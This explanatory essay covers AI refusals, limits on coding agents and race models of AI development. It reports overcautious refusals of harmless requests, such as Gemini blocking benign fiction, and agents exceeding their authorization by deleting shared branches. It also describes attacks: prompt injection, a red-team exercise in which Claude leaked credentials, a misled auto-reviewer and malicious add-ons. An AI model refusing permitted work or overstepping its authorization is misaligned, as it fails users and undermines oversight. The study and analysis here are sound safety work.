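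*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how models are trained to give safe completions. The model first learns from examples of reasoning about OpenAI's written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to how serious the harm would be, and rewards helpful ones, whether they do what the user asked or point to a safe alternative. Under a strict refusal rule, the model can only refuse a risky request. Safe completions also allow any partial answer that is safe enough, so the best allowed response (the constrained maximum) is at least as useful as a refusal.

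OpenAI reports that the method made models more helpful and also safer on dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes. Its evidence includes controlled experiments and a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3. The controlled experiments are better evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training.

Independent research also suggests that users mind partial answers less than refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 480 people, found that, compared with full answers, flat refusals drew the worst reactions and partial compliance the mildest. Other researchers have tried to make refusals more useful. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers it toward explaining its refusals and suggesting constructive alternatives.

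A partial answer is of little use to a security researcher who needs working attack code to test a company's defenses. A developer can check such users' identity and work, then apply a looser filter to their accounts. If half of the 4,995 harmless requests blocked in the earlier example came from professionals who passed this check, exempting them would let about 2,500 more requests through without changing the filter for anyone else.

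Giving vetted users a looser filter makes sense only if they misuse the model less often than others, or if the standard filter hinders them enough to justify the extra risk. A criminal who steals a vetted account also gets the looser filter. The checks cost money, and they favor people whose employer can vouch for them over students and independent researchers, who may have equally good reasons for their requests.

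### Complaints and departures

Refusals clearly annoy people. The argument about competition also requires annoyed users to switch to another provider, and there is much less evidence that they do.

Some of the clearest evidence that refusals annoy users comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Stefan Pasch analyzed about 50,000 of these votes in 2025. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for ordinary answers, according to a summary by Kireyev (2026) in *RAW*. Ordinary answers can win less than half the time because voters can also declare a tie. Voters already have the other answer on the screen, though, and give up nothing by choosing it. Pasch also did not adjust for differences between the requests models refused and the ones they answered.

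People may prefer even a wrong answer to a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of 18 responses. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal made it more satisfying when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Participants did not rate a system's other answers as more accurate when it sometimes declined to answer. The refusals in this experiment were for lack of knowledge, not for safety.

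Kireyev used public logs of conversations with 15 models to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse one user's request and answer an almost identical one from somebody else. Kireyev treated this variation as a natural experiment, adjusting for the content of the request and how risky it looked.

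Some models appeared in two sets of conversations, and 13 of the resulting estimates were precise enough to interpret. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment made a large difference for some models. For example, users of one model, Koala, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal in the raw data, but only 3 points less likely after adjustment, which could be chance. People who send risky requests tend to stop early whatever the model does, so the raw figure included departures that would have happened without a refusal.

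The effect also varied by model version and user group. It was largest for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 17 points, and fell to about 10 points for the January 2024 version. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but 2.9 points in a sample with many more risky requests.

However, sending another message after a refusal is a poor sign of satisfaction. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, 78% of the follow-up messages that contained any text repeated the refused request or pushed it further. Someone who closes a chat after a refusal may also return later, and Kireyev did not measure whether people stopped using the service. The logs come from research websites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and the models in them are no longer current.

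Kireyev also cites a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot that did look at long-term departures. Of the users who left, about 45% did so after a single exchange in which the chatbot failed to make progress. This figure doesn't show how likely users were to leave after such an exchange.

The total effect on a service depends on how common refusals are. If a model refused 3% of opening requests, and each refusal cut the chance of another message by 10 percentage points, about 3 conversations in 1,000 would end early because of refusals. A developer could easily overlook a loss this small. But most of those conversations would come from the few people whose work often triggers refusals, and they have the most reason to switch.

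### The Gemini app in August 2026

Stricter filters may have driven users away from Google's Gemini app. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, a small website critical of AI, collected complaints from users who traced a change in the app's behavior to an update around August 26, 2026. They said the app blocked fiction that mentioned blood and flagged a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. According to MWM, an app-tracking company cited in the article, Gemini's rating on the Google Play store had fallen from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

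That fall almost certainly reflects only some of the app's ratings. Around the start of June, ClickYourApp's *Google Gemini*, a page of app store data, showed an average of 4.6 stars on Google Play from 35.8 million ratings. Lowering that average to 3.86 would take more than 9 million new ratings, even if they were all one star. MWM's figure probably covers a much smaller group, such as people who wrote reviews after the update, and unhappy users may be more likely to write one.

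A similar fall had happened nearly three months earlier for other reasons. MWM's *Google Gemini v1.2026.2171801 Fuels User Backlash with Increased AI Hallucinations* reports that the iPhone app's rating dropped from 3.66 to 2.87 stars after an update on June 3. MWM attributed this to false answers and the removal of image editing tools. Just before the update, Apple's App Store showed an average of 4.7, compared with MWM's 3.66, which also suggests that MWM counts a different and less satisfied group.

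Gemini's average App Store rating hardly changed over the summer. ClickYourApp listed 4.7 stars from 1.78 million ratings around the start of June, and AppFollow's *Google Gemini* listed 4.7 from 2.27 million after September 23. If both counts cover the same store, the roughly 490,000 ratings added in between must have averaged about 4.3 or higher to keep the rounded figure at 4.7. iPhone users may have had a different experience from Android users, but these ratings are hard to reconcile with a widespread backlash against the app.

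Complaints continued in the autumn. In a poll of more than 1,200 readers of the technology site Android Authority, over 60% said that Gemini had become worse in recent months (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*). The poll was about Gemini in general, not its filters, and readers chose whether to vote. Neither the poll nor the ratings measure how many people stopped using the app.

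The evidence is firmer that one business switched models. On August 6, before the disputed update, the role-play game Fables.gg replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The company complained in its *Patch Notes 26.04* (2026) that Google's Pro models had been "underperforming lately after some changes from Google," and described Grok as more intelligent, better suited to role-play and slightly cheaper. Google's changes may have included stricter filters, but Fables.gg did not cite them as a reason for switching.

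A change in filters can be a serious problem for a business built on another company's model. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reports that an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview appeared to override the safety settings developers had chosen. Apps for trauma survivors, which have to handle descriptions of sexual violence, stopped working properly. Such a business has a much stronger reason to change suppliers than a user who is occasionally refused an answer.

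Individual users can also take a refused request to another assistant without closing their account. The AI Downside's *'Responsible AI at Work'* (2026) quotes a person who asked four assistants to draw the video game character Sonic the Hedgehog. Claude declined because of copyright, which is not a safety restriction, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok complied. Someone who regularly switches like this may keep paying for the assistant that refused, in which case its developer loses some of their use but subscriber numbers would not show it. Some users avoid refusals by choosing open models without safeguards.

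## Limits on what AI agents may do alone

An agent that keeps stopping for permission inconveniences its user more than a chatbot that refuses a question. The chatbot's user loses one answer and can ask elsewhere, but people use agents to hand over a long task and do something else in the meantime. The same independence makes agents dangerous. Unlike a chatbot's bad advice, which a person can read before acting on it, an agent's mistake may do damage, such as deleting files, before anyone has a chance to review it.

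AI agents become both more useful and more dangerous as they improve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine at Anthropic, which says it has made its developers more productive.

### Advice or action

The strictest limit would let AI systems give advice but never act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this kind of "tool AI" in 2011, using Google Maps as an example. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

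Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues, partly on economic grounds, that advice-only systems will lose to agents. If human checks take up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program, so improving the program can at most double its trading speed.

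As AI gets faster, checking its actions takes up a larger share of the total time. If an agent works for 50 minutes and its user spends 10 minutes approving its actions, approval takes a sixth of the total time. If a newer model does the same work in 5 minutes and approval still takes 10, approval takes two-thirds.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than systems that only give advice. An agent can choose which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to work on a problem, and these choices improve even its answers to questions. Because an agent can also refrain from acting, it can do everything an advice-only system can, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best advice-only system.

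The argument works well against a ban on all action, but developers can also let an AI take some actions and forbid others. Trading programs buy and sell without waiting for approval, but their firms tightly restrict which trades they can make. An agent that sorts invoices has to read them and fill in a spreadsheet, but it doesn't need the password to the company's bank account. A system can also choose its training examples or think for longer without access to anyone's files, so it can have much of the extra intelligence without broad powers. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent far more widely if it can read a database but not change it.

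It is harder to set narrow limits on a general-purpose agent, because users often can't list in advance what a task will require. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Agents often had good reasons to use files outside the project, since programs read settings stored elsewhere and installers write to shared folders. But 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved harm outside the project.

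### Asking before each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally read files freely but asked its user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. An attentive user can catch serious mistakes when reviewing these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches," meaning outdated versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete versions on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Such mistakes can be permanent. Users could not fully recover their losses in 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome.

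Agents that need approval for some actions interrupt their users often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, 720 would have needed the user's approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that frequent approval requests prevent users from starting a large task and walking away.

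Users approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic put the rate at 93% in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission requests, though people can reject a plan simply because they want something different.

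A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, which may explain the low overall rate. Their lower stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline, which one would expect from approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing many of them.

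Researchers outside the AI companies have found similar patterns. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) studied people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they commented less, while their approval rate for human-written code fell. Some of the change may be justified trust, but Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain it better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the actions outside the agent's task went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

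Asking for permission can be worse than not asking if the user is inattentive. In the earlier example of an agent moving a company's records, the unrestricted agent was worth 80 on average, and the agent that asked permission was worth 90, assuming the user caught every mistake. If the user catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the work is still slower, and the company still loses records worth 200 in about 8.6% of cases. The agent that asks permission is then worth 90 − 0.086 × 200, or about 73. The user would have to catch at least half of the mistakes for the requests to be worthwhile.

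Many users turn permission requests off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, and 62% of users have disabled them at some point or told the program not to ask again about certain commands. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written standing rules to approve commands, many broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits at OpenAI, where frustrated users switched to full access or wrote overly broad rules.

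Some of these users have changed how they supervise the agent rather than abandoning supervision. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. The 18 software workers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described setting limits beforehand, watching the agent work or reviewing the result, depending on the risk and how much time they had. Watching for trouble takes less effort than approving every step, but a person can't interrupt a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

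Users frustrated by an agent's limits can turn them off instead of switching to a rival. Anthropic kept permission requests as the default until August 2026, but by then the requests no longer protected many of its users.

### Confining the agent

Sandboxing confines an agent to limits set in advance. The agent can work freely in certain folders and contact certain websites, and the operating system blocks the rest. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents this mainly as a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Even if the agent follows those instructions, it can't send a password to a server that isn't on the allowed list.

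Confinement also helps when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that included sending login credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would reliably have prevented this, since Claude was doing what its user had asked.

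A confined agent also needs to ask for permission less often, because most of its work stays inside the boundary. Anthropic found that confinement cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* reports that confined agents in Cursor, another coding product, stop 40% less often than unconfined ones. About 93% of the actions in OpenAI's sample stayed inside the boundary. The companies measured different things, so these figures don't show whose confinement works best.

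Confinement can block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of it stopping software tests, preventing programs from being built and cutting off access to graphics chips. Some products then offer to run the blocked command without confinement, and when these offers keep appearing, users turn confinement off altogether. Confinement also doesn't protect the files inside the boundary, which the agent needs to change to do its job.

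Zhong and colleagues compared six major coding agents and found that only Codex and Cursor confined commands by default. Both could offer to run a blocked command unconfined. Three others confined commands only if the user turned confinement on, and one had no confinement. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also starts with network access off. The code editor Zed now confines its agent's commands by default too.

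Zhong and colleagues built a system that lets an agent work freely on files but holds its changes until the user accepts them. The agent can also inspect and undo what it has done. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the system, about 99% of the time, with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, they noticed and corrected the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. The system makes deleting files much less dangerous, but it can't undo the leak of a password.

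Anthropic went further with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because most of its users can't judge whether a command is safe. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and can reach only the folders and services that the user connects. In the first version, a tired user could not grant an exception. That version also stopped working entirely whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic fixed this by moving the part that handles the conversation outside the virtual machine, and kept most of the protection by still running commands inside it.

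### Automatic approval

Automatic approval uses a model to review risky actions so that a person doesn't have to review each one. In Claude Code's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, routine actions such as reading files go ahead at once, and a separate model reviews riskier ones. When that model blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. OpenAI's Auto-review similarly checks actions that would take Codex outside its confinement. In OpenAI's sample, it approved 713 of 720 such actions. Codex found another way to proceed after 4 of the 7 rejections, leaving the user with 3 interruptions instead of 720.

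These reviewers make the same two kinds of error as misuse filters. In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized. Even a low rate of false blocks adds up over a long task. If each of 200 actions had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one false block would be about 55% (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Users can tolerate this because a false block usually makes the agent try again rather than ending the task.

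Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers, who had blocked 13.6%. If it did as well in the company-records example and caused no delay, the agent would be worth 100 − 0.1 × 0.11 × 200, or about 98. A careful person might still catch more than auto mode, and Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, since testers misled it.

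Automatic approval has been popular. It accounts for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, and the payroll company Gusto adopted Claude's auto mode because its engineers were turning off the checks entirely to avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes, although productive teams may be more likely to adopt it. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. This removed a restriction that users disliked, but if Anthropic's tests reflect ordinary use, most users are now better protected.

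Users have little reason to turn off a limit that rarely interrupts them. A company can also prevent individual employees from turning limits off. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes confinement rules that the company's staff can't override. It is too early to know whether these designs will last for years, but they have already avoided the approval fatigue that Anthropic noticed within weeks of launching Claude Code.

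### OpenClaw

Some people want an agent with very few limits. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, then called Warelay, in November 2025. This free agent runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps and can use the user's email, calendar and files. By March 2, 2026, about 247,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A star is only a bookmark, but few projects attract so many so quickly. The Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai soon announced services based on OpenClaw.

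Security problems followed almost immediately. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 harmful add-ons between January 27 and February 1, some disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools. In March the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), a study of 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub reports, identified 521 security weaknesses of 59 known types. These are reported weaknesses, so the count doesn't measure how many users were harmed.

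ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, two of them serious and none critical, and that the developers fixed all those that needed action. Fixing flaws makes the agent safer without removing the broad access that attracted its users.

OpenClaw's popularity is good evidence that people want agents that can do a lot, but weaker evidence that they reject safety limits, because OpenClaw was also free and worked through apps they already used. One of its maintainers warned in January that it was too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Version 2.0, released in August, made it easier for such people to install but left confinement off by default.

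## How competition between developers acts on safety limits

A developer that sees users choosing less restricted products, such as OpenClaw, has to decide whether to relax its own limits. The best choice depends partly on what its rivals do. Economists study such decisions with games, which are simplified models that list the choices open to each player and how each player fares under every combination of choices.

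### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers sell similar AI systems, and each can keep a safety limit or drop it. If both keep it, each earns 10. If only one drops it, that developer takes customers from its rival and earns 14, while the rival earns 4. If both drop it, neither gains an advantage, accidents put some customers off AI altogether, and each earns 7.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops the limit |
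|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | 10 | 4 |
| Drop the limit | 14 | 7 |

The developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns more by dropping the limit, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it.

Now suppose a developer loses 5 by dropping the limit, because customers leave after an accident or a court awards damages. Dropping it then earns 9 if the rival keeps the limit and 2 if the rival drops it. Keeping it still earns 10 and 4 in those two cases, so keeping it is better whatever the rival does. The developers still compete for the same customers, but competition no longer gives either a reason to drop the limit.

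Any charge above 4 has this effect. If the charge is below 3, dropping the limit is still better in both cases. Between 3 and 4, each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival. With a charge of 3.5, for example, dropping the limit earns 10.5 against a rival that keeps it, but only 3.5 against a rival that has dropped it. The market could therefore settle with one developer keeping the limit and the other dropping it.

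Whether developers drop the limit therefore depends on who pays for the harm. If dropping it does 20 worth of damage to strangers who cannot sue, the developers' earnings are the same as in the table, and both drop it. If courts make a developer pay for a quarter of that damage, dropping the limit costs it 5, and both keep the limit.

Developers also face the same rivals repeatedly. Suppose they play the original game every quarter, and each keeps the limit until the other drops it, then drops it permanently. A developer that drops the limit first gains 4 in that quarter and loses 3 in every later one. If a unit of profit next quarter is worth δ today, keeping the limit is at least as good when

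3δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 4,

which means δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. A company that plans even a few years ahead easily meets this condition. If the rival takes two quarters to notice, however, the gain lasts twice as long and δ must be at least 0.76. Anyone can test a chatbot's refusals on the day they change, but a rival's training run is hard to see from outside. The threat of retaliation should therefore protect limits on use better than limits on pace.

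### When markets, courts and regulators reward safety

In most industries, companies already lose money in some way when they sell unsafe products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes three sources of this pressure. Customers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or buy another, courts make companies compensate people who are injured, and regulators set standards and impose fines. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that these pressures make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

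The same pressures are weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and developers may not know either, because they cannot test every input or fully explain a model's decisions. Much of the harm also falls on people other than the buyer. For example, a biased program for assessing defendants before trial harms the defendants more than the court that bought it. Liability is also a weaker deterrent in the worst cases, because a company cannot pay out more than it has, so its owners lose the same amount whether the damage equals the company's value or is a hundred times greater.

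Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety. Four of them correspond to the payoffs in the two-developer game:

- A large shared benefit from cooperation raises the 10 that each developer earns when both keep the limit.
- Low exposure raises the 4 earned by a developer that keeps it alone.
- A small advantage from cheating lowers the 14.
- A large shared loss when everyone cheats lowers the 7.

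The fifth condition is trust. In the original game trust changes nothing, because a developer does better by dropping the limit even if its rival is certain to keep it. Trust starts to matter if the payoff for dropping the limit alone falls from 14 to below 10, the payoff when both keep it. Each developer would then keep the limit if it expected the other to do so, and drop it otherwise.

The argument that competition leads to a race to the bottom also assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, because latecomers can copy a pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. They also point out that a company far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed.

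### Races to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race in which safety slows a team down. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first transformative AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, the winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

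The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, so a team doesn't care who wins when e = 0 and considers losing as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − 0.2. Winning is then worth slightly less than s − 0.2 to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to overtake if

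(1 − e)s ≥ s − 0.2, or s ≤ 0.2/e.

With full enmity, the leader can still win only if its safety level is no higher than 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. With enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams and increasing the enmity between them can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can information about the teams' capabilities. For example, a leader with full enmity who knows that its lead is only 0.01 has to cut its safety to 0.01. Teams that don't know how close the race is have less reason to cut safety that much.

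Teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a related choice. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, the firms put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

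Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms is above a critical level, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because a firm suffers from the catastrophe whether or not it takes part. Suppose a firm is worth 100, AGI would add 50 for the winner, and building it carries a 60% chance of destroying everything. If nobody else were building AGI, the firm should stay out, since building it would be worth 40% of 150, or 60, and staying out would be worth 100. But if a rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth 40% of 100, or 40, while joining with an even chance of winning is worth 40% of 125, or 50.

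This could explain why executives warn about AI while building it, as UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the researchers work, points out in its account of the paper. It could also explain why some ask for regulation, since an industry-wide rule would reduce the pressure to keep up. More money for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it may also lower the risk, because they can spend more on safety too.

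### Whether rivals can slow down together

Developers can also change speed in response to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a constant rate, which is slower than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

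A firm's profits grow as its own technology improves and shrink as its rival's does. In one example, a firm advancing at full speed adds 2 to the growth rate of its own profits and subtracts 1 from its rival's, while safety knowledge advances at half that speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety knowledge, each loses 1 from its own slower progress but avoids 0.5 of the damage from its rival, so its growth rate falls by 0.5. If only one firm slows, its growth rate falls by 1 because its rival is still advancing at full speed.

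The outcome depends on how these costs compare with the risk of disaster, measured as a rate in the same units:

- Below 0.5, the risk is too low to justify slowing down, and the firms race.
- Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may either race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

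Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a firm that has a small lead. If it slows until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, the firm ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout, which is enough to make racing the better choice. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, both firms would do better by holding back.

In this model, greater danger can lead firms to hold back even without government intervention. But they have to know how large the danger is, and safety knowledge has to be reasonably close behind. If it is too far behind, the leader would have to wait so long that it would rather keep racing, even at high risk.

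Secrecy makes it harder for developers to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it, so a firm can build a lasting lead before anyone reacts. In the middle range of risk, the firms can hold back together only if the delay before rivals see a new model is short enough. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten that delay.

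*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines firms that can stop developing a new technology only once, and permanently. The danger comes from development itself and disappears when development stops. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will follow. Both may keep racing until disaster if the news travels slowly, or if each firm has too little trust that its rival is rational and will ever stop. When trust is moderate, faster news can do harm, because it gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

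Some developers describe their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### Gan's race between three laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan numerically models a race of this kind between three laboratories. It takes place during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

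Slower development gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing models. In Gan's main scenario, the extra research time matters more, so slowing down reduces the total risk. The scenario has three laboratories, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys all three. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5.

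| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan's figures for the race are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research, and then adjusted the value of a head start until the laboratories in the model chose to do so. The paper therefore provides no evidence that competition will produce an 18-month takeoff or a 75% risk. It calculates how much slower and safer the takeoff would be under a common rule if those figures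 were right.

The figures for the common rule depend on the same inputs. When Gan assumed a 25% risk for the race, a common rule lowered it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The rule is also the one that maximizes the laboratories' joint value, which excludes the public's losses in a catastrophe and customers' benefits from getting better AI sooner.

The laboratories finish in under six years even though they spend only 0.06% of computing power on capability research. This is because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, a roughly 2,900-fold increase over 69 months. If computing power grew more slowly, such a small share would take much longer to produce the same result.

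### How much of the race comes from the contest

Gan separates the reasons for racing by asking how much another month of delay would have to reduce the industry's accumulated hazard, roughly the sum of its monthly risks, before a laboratory would accept it. Under a common rule, the laboratories would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points. It counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed creates, which raises the requirement to 0.75 points, and the chance of losing the prize adds another 7.5.

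The contest accounts for most of this requirement largely because Gan chose its strength to explain the assumed racing speed. Gan's calculation of the contest's effect on the risk of catastrophe is more informative, though the result depends on the order in which the causes are removed. If speed stopped affecting who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

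If instead each laboratory first had to count all the hazard from its own research, the risk would fall to 33% with the contest still in place. Removing the contest afterward would account for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard gives every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

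Averaged over both orders, competition for leadership accounts for about 65% of the reduction. If the race carries a 25% risk, competition's average share is 44%, so the laboratories' disregard for the risk they impose on each other matters more. Whether competition for leadership is the main cause of excessive speed therefore depends on how dangerous the race is.

### One laboratory's restraint

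Restraint by a single laboratory has a much weaker effect than a common rule. If one laboratory in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formula, they would finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The risk of catastrophe falls to 57%, but a common rule would reduce it about four times as much.

Because of its restraint, the laboratory finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. A milder pledge puts it at less of a disadvantage but also reduces the risk less. If the laboratory cuts its research share to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46%, and the risk falls only to 68%.

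A small slowdown by one laboratory might make its rivals speed up. In Gan's model, their response depends on the ratio of the prize to what a laboratory keeps if it loses. With three laboratories, rivals also slow down if the ratio is above three, and speed up if it is below three. Gan's main scenario is exactly at this threshold, so a very small slowdown has no effect on rivals.

Devoting more computing power to safety reduces risk, but faster racing cancels part of the gain. When Gan raised every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%, the laboratories increased capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk fell to 54%. By the same reasoning, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, not to slow the race.

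Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the pace that a common rule would set if each immediately published everything it learned about improving AI, because none could get ahead by hurrying. In practice, laboratories publish after delays and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also read what they published.

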